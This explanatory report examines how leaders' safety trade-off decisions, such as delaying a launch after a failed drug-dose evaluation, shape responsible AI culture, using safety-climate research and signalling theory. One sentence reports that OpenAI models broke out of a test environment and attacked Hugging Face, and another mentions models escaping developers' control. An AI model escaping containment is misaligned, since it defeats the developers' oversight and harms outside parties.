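# How leaders' decisions on safety trade-offs shape responsible AI culture in companies

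## What are safety trade-offs, stated principles and company culture?

Responsible AI culture is the habits and expectations that people in a company share about preventing harm from its AI systems. It affects, for example, whether a tester reports a bad result to a manager that afternoon or waits until after the launch. Many companies that build or sell AI publish principles on safety and fairness. Their leaders sometimes face safety trade-offs, in which they have to choose between those principles and a launch date, a contract or a lead over a rival. Researchers on workplace safety have long argued that employees learn the company's real priorities from such choices. They developed this argument by studying places like factories and army units, and AI companies are a newer setting for it.

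### A failed test two weeks before launch

Suppose a company sells a general-purpose AI assistant. It plans to release a new version in two weeks, and a hospital group will start using it that day to answer patients' questions. The company promises on its website, "We release nothing until it is safe for everyone who will use it." The company runs an evaluation, a set of test questions, on each model before release. When asked in Spanish about drug doses, the new model gives a dangerous answer 4 times in 100. The company's limit is 1 in 100, and the English answers are well within it. The version already on sale also fails on these questions. The testers think retraining and retesting would take six weeks. The hospital group has an offer from a rival company, and the executive who runs the product must decide what to do.

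She could hold the launch for six weeks. She could launch on time for everyone else and tell the hospital group that the assistant is not ready for patients, which risks losing the contract. She could switch off medical answers in the version that customers already use. She could move thirty engineers and some computing power from the next model to the fix, and perhaps finish it in three weeks. Or she could launch on time with a small-print warning that the assistant makes mistakes.

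A safety trade-off decision is a choice in which the safer option means giving up time, money, customers or competitive position. If fixing a safety problem took only an afternoon, there would be no trade-off, and nobody would learn much from watching a leader do it. The term applies whichever option the leader chooses, so it covers launching a product with a warning in the small print as well as delaying the launch.

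Her first four options are the common forms of the safer choice: delaying a launch, refusing a use or a customer, withdrawing a product, and diverting staff or computing power to safety. Delay is the easiest to find in the public record. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has paused internal training and held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its safety standards, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The company says its September pause set it back competitively, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. Its rival Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, delayed pretraining, the first long stage of building a model, by six weeks. Anthropic said the decision was independent of any safety incidents, according to a TechCrunch report relayed in InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες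 ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

Refusal and withdrawal differ mainly in who feels the loss. When a company refuses a customer, it loses revenue it had hoped for, but when it withdraws a product, people lose something they already use, and they complain. Resources diverted to safety are the hardest for outsiders to see. In July 2026 OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the monitoring OpenAI then introduced adds about 20% in computing overhead. Customers may never notice this overhead, but researchers waiting for computing time probably will.

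The invented timetable allows more time than OpenAI had in 2026. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in its unreleased Astra model. It had reached that conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and tests run "over the past few days". Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the Critical level needs safeguards while it is still in development, whether or not anyone plans to release it. A test result can therefore force a decision long before any launch.

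### Stated principles and enacted priorities

Stated principles are what a company says it values, in published principles, policies or speeches. Enacted priorities are what the company's decisions, budgets and rewards show it puts first. The sentence on the invented company's website is a stated principle, and the company's employees will know more about its enacted priorities in two weeks.

The distinction comes from research on industrial safety. Zohar and Luria (2005), in *A Multilevel Model of Safety Climate*, separate the policies that an organisation formally declares from the ones it puts into practice, and hold that only the latter indicate its true priorities. They reason that safety and output may support each other over the long run but compete on a given day, so workers need to know which takes priority. Workers can learn this most quickly by watching what happens when the two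 conflict. In Zohar and Luria's example, a supervisor tells workers to disregard certain safety procedures whenever production falls behind schedule. The written procedures stay the same, but the workers know not to rely on them. Production pressure, meaning pressure to meet output, launch or revenue targets that competes with safety work, exposes the gap between declared policy and practice.

They add that employees cannot infer a priority from an isolated practice and have to see a clear and stable pattern. One delayed launch is therefore weak evidence of a company's priorities, even for people inside it. The executive's colleagues will compare the delay with the last three launches, the bonus scheme and the size of the testing team, which may well outweigh it.

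A gap between stated principles and enacted priorities does not have to mean bad faith. Some companies have never faced an expensive choice, so their enacted priorities are unknown. Others have principles so loose that almost any decision would fit them. In the invented case, the executive could call 96 good answers in 100 safe without contradicting anything on the website. Frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general-purpose models, publish safety frameworks that set out which model capabilities call for which safeguards, and these are loose too. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of them against 65 criteria drawn from high-risk industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Most of the companies hedged significant steps, including a pause in development, with phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate".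 Stelling and colleagues conclude that outsiders would struggle to tell whether a company had kept its commitments. Employees see more than outsiders do, but they would have to judge the company against the same loose wording.

### Culture and safety climate

*Organizational Culture* (Schein, 1990), by the organisational psychologist Edgar Schein, defines culture as a pattern of basic assumptions that a group develops as it learns to cope with its problems. The assumptions have worked well enough for the group to treat them as valid, and it teaches them to newcomers as the correct way to perceive, think and feel. Schein divides culture into three levels. The first is artifacts, the things a visitor can see, which at the invented company would include the release checklist and the countdown clock in the lobby. The second is values, which people can put into words when asked. The third and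 deepest is assumptions that nobody discusses any more, for instance that a date promised to a customer does not change.

Those bottom assumptions usually began as values that held up over time. Culture changes slowly because people rarely argue about assumptions they no longer notice. Schein also holds that a group needs stability and a common history before it has a culture, and that an organisation with frequent turnover may have no overarching one. Parts of the same organisation can also have conflicting cultures. This matters for AI companies that have hired most of their staff within a few years. Such a company may have several cultures, and its testers and sales team may take quite different things for granted.

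Safety climate is narrower and easier to measure. It is employees' shared perception, measured by survey, of how highly safety ranks against other goals. In their review *Safety Climate in Organizations*, Griffin and Curcuruto (2016) stress that climate rests on descriptions of the workplace and should be kept apart from personal attitudes. A climate survey therefore has employees report whether managers put the schedule ahead of safety, not whether they personally think safety is important, since nearly everyone would say yes to the latter. The perception also has to be shared. If half the staff at the invented company think that safety comes first and half think it is for show, the average score doesn't represent either group's view.

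Griffin and Curcuruto treat climate as a snapshot of the surface of culture that gives some indication of what lies beneath. Schein trusts this snapshot less. He argues that a questionnaire fixes in advance which questions matter, and he doubts that surveys can measure something as abstract as culture at all. The disagreement comes partly from the separate origins of the two ideas. Schneider, González-Romá and colleagues recount in *Organizational Climate and Culture* that psychologists developed the study of climate and worked almost entirely with employee surveys, while early culture researchers borrowed from sociology and anthropology and immersed themselves in the places they studied.

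Many writers confuse safety culture with safety climate. Griffin and Curcuruto point out that numerous studies of "safety culture" use questionnaires that measure climate. Official definitions also blur the line. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Safety Culture* (2017) defines it as shared values, actions and behaviours that "demonstrate a commitment to safety over competing goals and demands", which combines values with visible conduct. The meaning of a claim that a decision "improved safety culture" therefore depends on what the researchers measured. If they used a survey a few months later, they measured climate, and the underlying assumptions may not have changed.

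In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) apply lessons from industrial disasters to AI and warn against managers treating culture as an operating system that a company can install. They argue that culture grows out of a history of incentives and power, so a training course cannot supply it.

### Who decides

In a case like the invented one, the head of the product, who is also responsible for its revenue, would often make the first decision. The chief executive and the board are above her. The company may also have a safety committee, whose power can range from giving advice to blocking a release.

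At the frontier companies, the published arrangements leave the main decision with executives. In the 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, a Safety Advisory Group of internal leaders recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the result. OpenAI was rewriting that framework in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), though OpenAI's November account still gives roles to the advisory group and the board committee. When the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed OpenAI to restructure, they obtained an unusual commitment that directors would consider only the company's mission, not stockholders' financial interests, in safety and security decisions. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) calls this the most important of twenty concessions.

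Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer together make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether development or deployment can go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees. The board and the trust need to give explicit approval only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar risks. The officer also reviews major contracts for consistency with the policy, which gives the company a formal point at which to refuse a customer.

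Anthropic is unusual in writing this much down. Stelling and colleagues found that most of the twelve frameworks did not make clear who had the final decision or a veto. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%, against 75% for Anthropic. The scores are based on documents from 2025, and a company may have a strong safety executive whom its framework doesn't mention. Still, employees who cannot tell who made a decision will find it hard to know whose priorities it reflects.

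The decision also depends on which team found the problem. Responsible AI teams work on harms that systems cause now, such as biased decisions, loss of privacy or, in the invented case, worse medical answers for Spanish speakers. Frontier safety teams work on severe risks from highly capable models, such as help with biological weapons or a model that escapes its developers' control. Researchers divide along much the same line, into the fields of AI ethics and AI safety. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) had a language model classify how each of 3,555 papers from the two fields dealt with the other field. It classed 95.4% of them as disengaged from the tensions between the two. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), a network analysis of over 6,000 papers, likewise found few links between the communities.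 Papers are only a rough guide to how companies organise their staff.

Anthropic's scaling policy covers only catastrophic risks, and the company handles other concerns through its usage policy and its research on societal impacts. A framework like this would not cover a failed test on drug doses in Spanish. With no published threshold for that failure, the response would depend more on how much weight the executive chose to give the result.

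It can be hard to tell from outside which safety teams a company has. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the two sides agree that senior staff in existing teams now hold separate responsibilities for areas such as biological and cyber risk. OpenAI adds that these leaders all report to its head of safety, but the two sides disagree about whether this arrangement still amounts to a team.

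### The claim to test

Together, these ideas form the causal claim that leaders' visible choices change what staff believe about the company's priorities, and that this belief changes what staff do.

Suppose the executive holds the launch and tells the whole company why. The following spring, another tester finds a smaller failure two days before a release. He can report it as a blocking problem or call it a known limitation. If the claim is right, he is more likely to report it as blocking than he would have been had she launched with the small print. According to Zohar and Luria, once people have worked out which goal ranks higher, they expect the company to reward and support behaviour that serves it, and they act on that expectation.

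Each step can fail. The executive may blame the delay on a technical hitch, so hardly anyone learns the real reason. Staff may hear the real reason but discount it because they suspect the product was late anyway. A delay that causes large losses is harder to explain away. This is the idea behind a costly signal, an act that reveals a priority because someone without that priority would be unlikely to accept the losses. Much also depends on behavioural integrity, which is how closely employees think a leader's words and actions match. A tester may also believe the executive but still keep quiet about a problem because his own manager wants the product released.

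The outcome can also appear without the cause. The company might respond to the failed test by automatically blocking any model that exceeds the limit, and the next tester would then report the problem whatever he thought of his leaders. Kroll and colleagues similarly stress that permission to raise a concern changes little unless the organisation has already decided to accept a short-term loss when someone does. Hiring could also explain the pattern, since a company that attracts careful people may both delay its launches and have testers who speak up, without the delays having caused the testers to do so.

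## Why would staff learn more from a leader's decision than from published principles?

The invented company promises on its website that nothing goes on sale until it is safe for everyone, and its rival probably promises much the same. Zohar and Polachek observe in *Discourse-Based Intervention for Modifying Supervisory Communication as Leverage for Safety Climate* that management in most companies, if not all, formally ranks employees' safety above competing goals, including profit. They are writing about accidents at work, but the same problem applies to AI principles. When nearly every company makes the promise, an employee can't tell from reading it whether her own company means it.

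Staff also have some reason to suspect that a company's published principles don't guide its daily work. A company gains legitimacy by adopting a safety policy, and it can keep that legitimacy while shielding its daily operations from the policy's demands. Researchers call this lasting gap between formal policy and daily practice decoupling, and Zohar and Polachek regard it as common. Organisational psychologists have described what employees look at instead of the policy, and economists and anthropologists have studied why an act that requires a sacrifice persuades people more than a statement does.

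### What employees watch

If Zohar and Luria are right that employees infer a company's priorities from conflicts between safety and output, the testers at the invented company learn much more in the two weeks before the hospital launch than in a quiet month when the evaluations pass and a launch goes ahead. They want to know which behaviour the company will reward, and they can work that out without admiring their leaders or caring about their motives.

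Zohar and Luria distinguish how highly safety ranks from how much employees agree on its rank, and they link that agreement to how consistently leaders act. If the executive holds this launch and then approves the next one on similar results, her colleagues may disagree about how highly safety ranks, even though they all saw both decisions.

Simons (2002), in *Behavioral Integrity*, looks instead at how well managers' words match their deeds, and especially at whether they keep promises. Halbesleben, Leroy, Simons and colleagues, in *Living Up to Safety Values in Health Care*, describe two effects on staff when the match is good. It makes clear that safety is a priority, so people follow the safety rules. It also convinces them that the leader's concern is genuine, so they feel able to admit mistakes and raise problems without fear of the consequences, which researchers call psychological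 safety. A tester who finds a failure two days before a release needs it, because he has to bring his manager unwelcome news. Behavioural integrity depends on how staff see the leader, so she can keep her word and get no credit if nobody on the staff knows what she did.

Schein classes published principles, such as formal statements of philosophy, creeds and charters, among the secondary mechanisms by which leaders shape a culture, along with office design and company legends. These reinforce what the primary mechanisms have established. The primary mechanisms are what leaders pay attention to, measure and control; how they react to critical incidents and crises; how they coach people and act as role models; and their criteria for giving out rewards and status and for hiring, promoting and dismissing people. Later editions of his textbook add how leaders allocate scarce resources.

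Schein's account of critical incidents explains how a single tense moment can shape how a group behaves. In his example, a member of a training group attacks its leader. The leader hits back, the others stay silent or approve, and the attacker apologises. The group begins to form a norm that nobody challenges the leader, because everyone saw the exchange while tension was high. If this happens again, the norm may become a belief and eventually an assumption. A tester who objects to a launch in front of the whole product team creates the same kind of incident, so the executive's response matters more than usual.

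### Why a costly act persuades

In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) asks how an employer can tell good applicants from poor ones before hiring them. In his numerical example, one group of workers produces 1 and the other produces 2. Education to level *y* costs the less productive group *y* and the more productive group *y*/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone who reaches a certain level, *y*\*, and 1 to everyone else. The less productive workers will not study to that level if 2 − *y*\* is less than 1, so *y*\* must be above 1. The more productive workers will if 2 − *y*\*/2 is more than 1, so *y*\* must be below 2. Any *y*\* between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups. If *y*\* is below 1, both groups reach it and the employer cannot tell them apart.

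Almost any executive would publish principles, but fewer would delay a launch. Unlike in the education example, the invented company loses the same six weeks of sales whoever runs it. But an executive who cares about the patients values the delay because fewer of them receive a dangerous answer, while one who doesn't care gains nothing from it. The delay therefore helps staff tell the two apart, as long as the lost sales are more than the indifferent executive would accept and less than the caring one would.

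Staff can also learn little from a leader's decision when the safe option would cost the company too much. If a delay would bankrupt the company, even an executive who sincerely cares about safety might launch.

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich proposed a different mechanism in 2009, which he called credibility-enhancing displays. People learn many of their beliefs from others and can be misled by those who profess beliefs they don't hold, so they look for acts that a person would be unlikely to perform without the belief. An example is eating a wild mushroom after saying that it is edible. The act doesn't have to be a sacrifice, since a person gives up almost nothing by eating a safe mushroom. Henrich's theory also explains how observers come to share a belief, while Spence's explains how an employer learns about an applicant. A tester who watches the executive delay a launch may therefore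 start to worry more about wrong drug doses himself.

In a 1990 essay, the economist David Kreps treated corporate culture as a kind of reputation. An employment contract can't cover every situation, so employees have to trust the company to behave well in situations that nobody foresaw. The company can earn that trust by following a simple principle that employees can recognise and check. Suppose the trust of its testers, who report problems early, is worth 10 to the company each year, and the company values each year's gain at half of the previous year's. Keeping the principle is then worth 10 + 5 + 2.5 and so on, or 20 in total. Breaking it would bring a single gain, after which the testers would stop trusting the company. The company will keep the principle if that gain is 15 and break it if the gain is 30. More generally, it keeps the principle as long as the gain from breaking it is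 less than *v*/(1 − *d*), where *v* is the yearly value of trust and *d* is the weight on next year compared with this one.

Spence's model covers people who enter a market so rarely that they have no reason to build a reputation for honest signals. For them, he notes, the cost of the signal serves the same purpose as reputation does for more prominent participants. An AI company's chief executive makes many decisions in front of the same staff, so both signal cost and reputation apply to her.

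### A worked example

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief from evidence, shows how much more staff can learn from a leader's act than from a statement. In a hypothetical group of 200 companies, leaders put safety first in 100 and don't in the other 100. An employee who knows only that her company is one of the 200 should put the chance that its leaders put safety first at 50%.

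Suppose 100 companies are sincere about safety and 100 are not, and that 95 of the sincere companies and 90 of the others publish a page of safety principles. Reading her company's page should raise an employee's belief that it is sincere from 50% to only 51%, because 95 of the 185 companies with a page are sincere. Now suppose that, when a test fails just before a launch, 60 of the sincere companies accept a costly delay and only 10 of the others do. If her company delays, her belief should rise to 86%, because 60 of the 70 companies that delay are sincere. If it launches over its testers' objections, her belief should fall to 31%, because 40 of the 130 companies that launch are sincere.

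A delay can also benefit the company commercially, perhaps because the product was unfinished or because customers admire caution. Many more insincere leaders would then choose it, say 50 in 100, and staff's belief that the leader is sincere should rise only to 55%. These figures are invented. The result depends on the percentage of sincere leaders who would take an action divided by the percentage of insincere leaders who would, which is about 1.06 for the principles page and 6 for the costly delay.

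| What staff see | Sincere leaders who would do it | Other leaders who would do it | Belief that leaders are sincere | Chance of a costly delay next time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | – | – | 50% | 35% |
| A principles page | 95% | 90% | 51% | 36% |
| A costly delay | 60% | 10% | 86% | 53% |
| A launch over objections | 40% | 90% | 31% | 25% |
| A delay that also pays | 60% | 50% | 55% | 37% |

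Staff do learn something when the principles page is missing. Only 5 of the sincere companies lack one, against 10 of the others, so an employee who finds no page should lower her belief that her company is sincere to 33%. A missing page therefore tells her more than a published one. Publishing more statements doesn't help much either. It would take about 33 pages to match the evidence from one costly delay, even if each page were independent evidence, and a company's thirty-third statement on safety plainly isn't.

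The arithmetic also supports Zohar and Luria's point about patterns. If the decisions are independent, two costly delays in a row raise the belief to 97%, while a delay followed by a launch over objections leaves it at 73%.

### Where the theories disagree

These six accounts usually all predict that staff will trust a choice that involves a sacrifice more than they trust a promise, but their predictions differ in less ordinary cases.

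An executive who says openly that speed comes first, and acts accordingly, is consistent in word and deed. Halbesleben and colleagues acknowledge that a leader could in principle have this behavioural integrity about a disregard for safety. Staff might trust her to mean what she says and still, on Zohar's account, conclude that safety ranks low. If another executive never mentions safety but always chooses it when it conflicts with the schedule, Zohar would expect a good safety climate. On Simons's account, she would earn less of the particular kind of trust he describes, because she has said nothing about safety for her actions to match.

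The theories also differ on what happens when the leader leaves. Zohar and Spence suppose that staff only read the leader's priorities, so they should have to work out her successor's afresh. Henrich's account implies that staff come to share her belief, so they should keep reporting problems for a while under someone who cares less. Schein would also expect the habit to survive once it had become an assumption that the group teaches to newcomers. For Kreps, the reputation belongs to the company, so the successor inherits it and has a financial reason to protect it, whatever the successor believes.

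Kreps differs most from Spence and Henrich in that financial reason. If a company delays a launch purely to protect its reputation, the delay isn't a sign of sincerity, but its testers can still rely on it to delay again while its reputation is worth more than the launch. They have reason to worry when the potential gains are unusually large, as with a model that the leaders think will decide the market. A company that cares only about its reputation would then launch, whereas a sincere one might still delay, and staff can't easily tell beforehand which kind they work for.

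Spence's reasoning also differs from Zohar and Luria's on whether staff learn more from one large loss or from frequent small decisions. By Spence's reasoning, one large loss can show more than many small ones, since small losses are easy to imitate. Zohar and Luria give more weight to frequency. They cite decision research in which people overweight recent and immediate outcomes, and they expect a supervisor's daily praise and criticism to shape behaviour more than distant rewards from the company. Someone could test this at a company with one famous safety delay and a manager who waives minor checks every week. Zohar and Luria's theories would suggest that staff there cut corners.

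### Four tests for a real decision

Judging a real decision requires estimating how likely leaders who don't put safety first would have been to make the same choice. Four questions help with that estimate.

A safety decision is stronger evidence of a leader's sincerity when the loss is large for the company and falls on the people who made the choice. An executive who keeps the launch date while testers work through three weekends to meet it has given up very little. Leaders must also have expected the loss when they decided. If a company refuses a contract, expecting to suffer for it, and then gains customers from the publicity, the refusal is still evidence of sincerity, because an insincere leader with the same expectations would have signed.

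How much staff learn about a leader from a decision depends partly on whether the leader had a free choice. If a regulator orders a delay, sincere and insincere leaders both comply, so staff's belief that the leader is sincere stays at 50%. Rules that a company has imposed on itself are harder to classify. A leader who follows a binding safety framework may have no choice at the time, but somebody chose to make the rule binding, and the company could often have rewritten it. Staff who see the leader comply then learn more about the company's reliability than about that leader.

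**Could staff see the decision and the reasons for it?** Suppose technical trouble delays 30% of launches at every company, regardless of what its leaders want, and staff can't tell those delays from the ones leaders choose. Sincere companies then delay 72% of launches and the others 37%, so a costly delay raises staff's belief that their company is sincere to only 66%, instead of 86%. An executive who blames a technical problem for a delay she chose teaches staff much less than she could have. Outsiders usually find it even harder than employees to tell why a launch was delayed, because they have only the company's announcement to go on.

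An insincere leader can also delay a release because the product is behind schedule, computing power is short, the company faces a lawsuit or the delay might bring good publicity. Anyone judging the delays and refusals that AI companies have announced has to consider these explanations. The companies' own accounts can't settle the matter, because an insincere company would give the same account.

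A decision can pass some of these tests and fail others. An expensive delay is good evidence of a leader's priorities, but it does nothing for the culture if no staff hear about it.

### Reasons to doubt the argument

Some employees will distrust any signal. One who starts out 10% confident that his leaders are sincere, perhaps after a string of broken promises, should rise to 40% after a costly delay, so he will still think they are probably insincere. A more thorough cynic decides that insincere leaders would have staged the delay anyway. For him, the example's 10% chance that insincere leaders would choose a costly delay becomes 50%, and such a delay is no better evidence of sincerity than a profitable one. This can be reasonable. Spence describes a loop in which employers revise their reading of a signal as they see how the people they hired turn out, and staff can do the same with their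 leaders' decisions. If a company delays a launch with great publicity and then cuts its testing team, staff would be right to discount the next delay.

Employees may see a leader's refusal, in particular, as marketing, and sometimes they will be right. Companies sell to customers who care about safety, and they recruit from a small pool of researchers, many of whom also care. The more a reputation for caution is worth, the less a company gives up by being cautious, and the less its caution shows about its motives. Kreps would reply that staff need leaders to act predictably more than they need them to have pure motives. That is a fair answer for a tester deciding whether to report a failure, at least until the company could gain an unusual amount by being less cautious.

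The worry that one decision is a poor guide to the next is harder to answer. In the example, a costly delay raises staff's belief that their leaders are sincere from 50% to 86%, but raises the chance of another costly delay only from 35% to 53%. Even sincere leaders delay only 60% of the time, so a tester who fully trusts his executive still can't count on her next decision. He may reasonably decide that an objection has about an even chance of success and that his manager will resent it either way.

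The example also assumes that leaders either put safety first or don't, but real leaders care about some harms and not others. Spence points out that a characteristic may be an informative signal for some types of job and not for others. Similarly, a company that holds back a model because it might help someone build a weapon has shown little about how it would handle a model that gives wrong drug doses in Spanish.

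Finally, some published statements can also be evidence of a leader's sincerity, because an insincere leader would be reluctant to make them. "We release nothing until it is safe" commits the invented company to almost nothing. "We will not release a model that gives dangerous dose advice more than 1 time in 100, in any language we sell in, and we will publish the results" would be awkward for a company that intended to ignore it. Suppose 60% of sincere leaders would publish that sentence and only 20% of the others. Reading it should raise an employee's belief that the leader is sincere from 50% to 75%, well over half the effect of a costly delay, even though the company has not yet given up any sales. Staff can also check the leader's next decision against it. The hedged wording that Stelling and colleagues found in most safety frameworks removes most of that value, because a company that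 never meant to pause could publish it just as easily.

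## Do leaders' choices change how staff behave in other hazardous industries?

In factories, hospitals and chemical plants, employees who think their managers put safety first take fewer risks, speak up more and have somewhat fewer accidents. Most of the evidence comes from surveys, which can show that the perception and the behaviour go together but rarely which came first. They measure how much employees think managers care about safety, not what staff did after a leader gave something up for it, so they test the claim about leaders' choices only indirectly. Laboratory experiments can show that a leader changes what followers do, but the participants risk only small sums of money.

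### Safety climate and accidents

In their meta-analysis *Workplace Safety*, Christian, Bradley-Geist and colleagues (2009) averaged the results of 90 studies of people in jobs from mining to food service. Their measure of safe behaviour covers obeying the rules as well as voluntary acts such as raising concerns and whistle-blowing. The table gives their average correlations, which they adjusted upwards to allow for imprecise questionnaires. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no link.

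| What employees perceive | Link with safe behaviour | Link with accidents and injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Safety climate, one person's view | 0.49 | −0.14 |
| Safety climate, a group's shared view | 0.51 | −0.39 |
| Management commitment to safety, one person's view | 0.40 | −0.21 |
| Management commitment to safety, a group's shared view | 0.51 | −0.36 |
| Quality of leadership in general, one person's view | 0.31 | −0.16 |

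The link with behaviour is fairly strong, and the link with accidents is weaker. Based on squared correlations, one person's view of the safety climate accounts for about 2% of the differences in accidents between people, while a group's shared view accounts for about 15% of the differences between groups. Zohar and Luria's theory would predict something like this, since they think a priority becomes clear when colleagues see the same pattern and agree on it. The gap may also arise because any one person has few accidents, so chance affects an individual's record more than a group's.

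The closest measure of leaders' choices in these surveys is management commitment, which is how far employees think management values safety and shows this in what it communicates and does. Its link with accidents at the group level rests on only three studies covering 80 groups. General leadership, which includes an inspiring style or a good relationship with one's manager, has slightly weaker links, but the margins of error overlap, so it may do nearly as much for safety.

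For a tester deciding whether to report a failure, the most useful comparison is between compulsory and voluntary behaviour. Individuals' views of the climate correlate 0.48 with following rules and 0.59 with voluntary acts. The margins of error overlap here too, but a stronger link with voluntary acts makes sense, because people have to follow rules whatever they think of their managers.

Surveys like these can mislead because a person in a good mood may describe both the managers and himself favourably. In the studies of individuals, 92% of the measures of behaviour and accidents came from the employees' own answers. The studies of groups rely less on such answers, and in them the link between climate and accidents was stronger in medical and official records (−0.42) than in self-reports (−0.21), although only two studies used self-reports. Records are incomplete too. A US government audit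 suggested that up to two-thirds of workplace injuries go unreported, partly because employees fear punishment, as Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010) note in *Safety Climate and Injuries*. If employees leave more injuries unreported where the climate is poor, the records will make those workplaces look safer than they are.

Leaders are also only one influence on safety climate. He, Wang and Payne (2019), in *How is safety climate formed?*, combined 136 studies of 38 possible influences. The quality of relationships between people at work had the strongest links with safety climate, followed by the organisation's general climate and leadership. Most of the studies measured the influence and the safety climate at the same time, so they can't show which came first.

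### Safety against production pressure

Because safety competes with production, Ghezzi, Probst and colleagues (2020), in *Multilevel Job Demands and Resources*, measured both safety climate and production pressure. They surveyed 1,375 employees of 33 small and medium-sized organisations in construction, transport, energy, health care and other sectors. Employees rated from 1 to 5 how often they took risks, such as ignoring safety regulations. They also rated their organisation's attention to safety and its pressure to produce from 1 to 7, and the researchers averaged each of these two ratings within each organisation.

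Staff scored 0.20 lower on risk-taking for each point higher on safety climate, and 0.44 higher for each point higher on production pressure. Organisations differed more in safety climate than in production pressure. Even allowing for this, a typical difference in pressure went with almost twice as large a change in risk-taking as a typical difference in safety climate.

Production pressure and safety climate also interact. Each extra point of production pressure went with an increase in risk-taking of 0.44 in organisations with an average safety climate, about 0.12 in those a point above average, and about 0.76 in those a point below. Pressure and safety climate were almost uncorrelated (−0.13, which could be chance), so some organisations push hard for output and still persuade staff that safety matters. An AI company racing to launch might do the same.

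These effects are smaller than they look, because only 19% of the differences in risk-taking lay between organisations, and the rest lay between people in the same organisation. The two climates explained about two-thirds of that 19%, or about 13% of all the differences. Ghezzi and colleagues surveyed employees only once, in organisations that had agreed to take part, and relied on what employees said about themselves. Employees who cut corners may blame pressure from above as an excuse.

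### Managers who keep their word

Halbesleben and colleagues surveyed 658 nurses at four hospitals in the American Midwest three times, six months apart, to study the effects of behavioural integrity. The nurses rated whether their head nurse's words about safety matched his or her actions, whether they felt able to express their opinions to the head nurse, and how often they bypassed safety procedures to save time. They also listed their own injuries, such as needlesticks, and said which they had reported to the hospital.

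Nurses who gave their head nurse a higher rating in the first survey had slightly fewer injuries (a correlation of −0.19) and slightly less severe ones (−0.21) a year later. The rating had almost no link with the share of their injuries that they reported a year later (0.09). Nurses who felt able to speak openly to their head nurse at the start, however, reported a larger share of their injuries six months later (0.39). If testers resemble nurses, a leader who keeps her word gets more bad news mainly when people also feel safe bringing it to her.

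Because of the hospitals' confidentiality rules, the researchers couldn't record which nurses worked for which head nurse. They therefore can't tell whether nurses with the same boss agreed about that boss, and a low rating may reflect a demanding ward or a pessimistic nurse. In 2015, Tony Simons and colleagues pooled the wider research on behavioural integrity and found that employees who see a match between a manager's words and deeds also tend to trust the manager more, do their jobs better and help colleagues more. But when the same employee rates both the manager and the outcome, a general liking for the manager can produce the same result.

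In a 2015 article on the value of corporate culture, the economists Luigi Guiso, Paola Sapienza and Luigi Zingales found that about 85% of the companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US firms, advertised their values on their websites. These advertised values had no reliable link with financial performance. But companies performed better when their employees gave management higher survey ratings for being honest and ethical and for acting in line with its words.

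This finding fits the idea that stated principles do little to distinguish companies when nearly all of them have such principles. The finding is weaker evidence about safety because the outcome was financial. A profitable company can also afford to keep more of its promises, so good performance may have led to the high integrity scores.

### Which came first?

Many studies of safety climate survey employees and compare their answers with accidents from the previous year. Beus and colleagues argue that these studies measure how accidents change the climate, although most of the researchers meant to measure how the climate affects accidents. When a machine crushes a worker's hand, everyone nearby learns something about how much the company cares about safety, and their survey answers may simply reflect that.

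When Beus and colleagues separated the studies by timing, a group's safety climate had a correlation of −0.24 with injuries after the survey and −0.29 with injuries before it. The difference is small, and each figure is based on only 10 or 11 samples. Accidents therefore seem to shape the climate at least as much as the climate predicts accidents. If both are true, an injury could lower confidence in management, which could lead to carelessness and another injury.

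Perceived management commitment predicted later injuries better than any other aspect of safety climate. Its correlation was −0.30 with later injuries and −0.22 with earlier ones, and it was the only aspect whose link with later injuries held up across settings. But employees' ratings of management's safety practices had almost no link with later injuries (−0.09). Workplaces with better ratings for safety procedures and safety communication had slightly more injuries afterwards (both 0.19), though four samples are too few to rule out chance. This fits poorly with the theory that staff learn from what leaders visibly do, because ratings of particular practices should then predict injuries at least as well as a general impression of commitment.

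Payne, Bergman and colleagues (2010), in *Leading and lagging*, made a cleaner comparison by studying 62 sites of one large chemical manufacturer, all with the same top management and definition of an incident. They surveyed 7,728 employees and matched the answers with fires, spills and property damage in the year before and the year after. Safety climate had similar correlations with incidents in both years. For example, employees' ratings of routine housekeeping had a correlation of −0.40 with small fires in the previous year and −0.44 in the following year.

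However, only 15 of the 288 correlations between survey questions and types of incident were statistically significant, about as many as chance alone would produce. Fourteen of the 15 involved one of two questions, about housekeeping and whether someone promptly corrects safety problems, which makes chance a less likely explanation. But the incident types overlap (a fire that damages property counts under both headings), so one chance correlation can appear several times.

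Staff's answers about whether site management focused on safety in its audits and inspections had no link with any kind of incident, and neither did their answers about whether operators could shut down equipment when a safety device failed. Payne and colleagues suggest this was because the company was so good on these points that its sites hardly differed. But in their figures, answers to these two questions varied more from site to site than answers about housekeeping. In this company, at least, staff's views on housekeeping were a better guide to accidents than their views on what management paid attention to.

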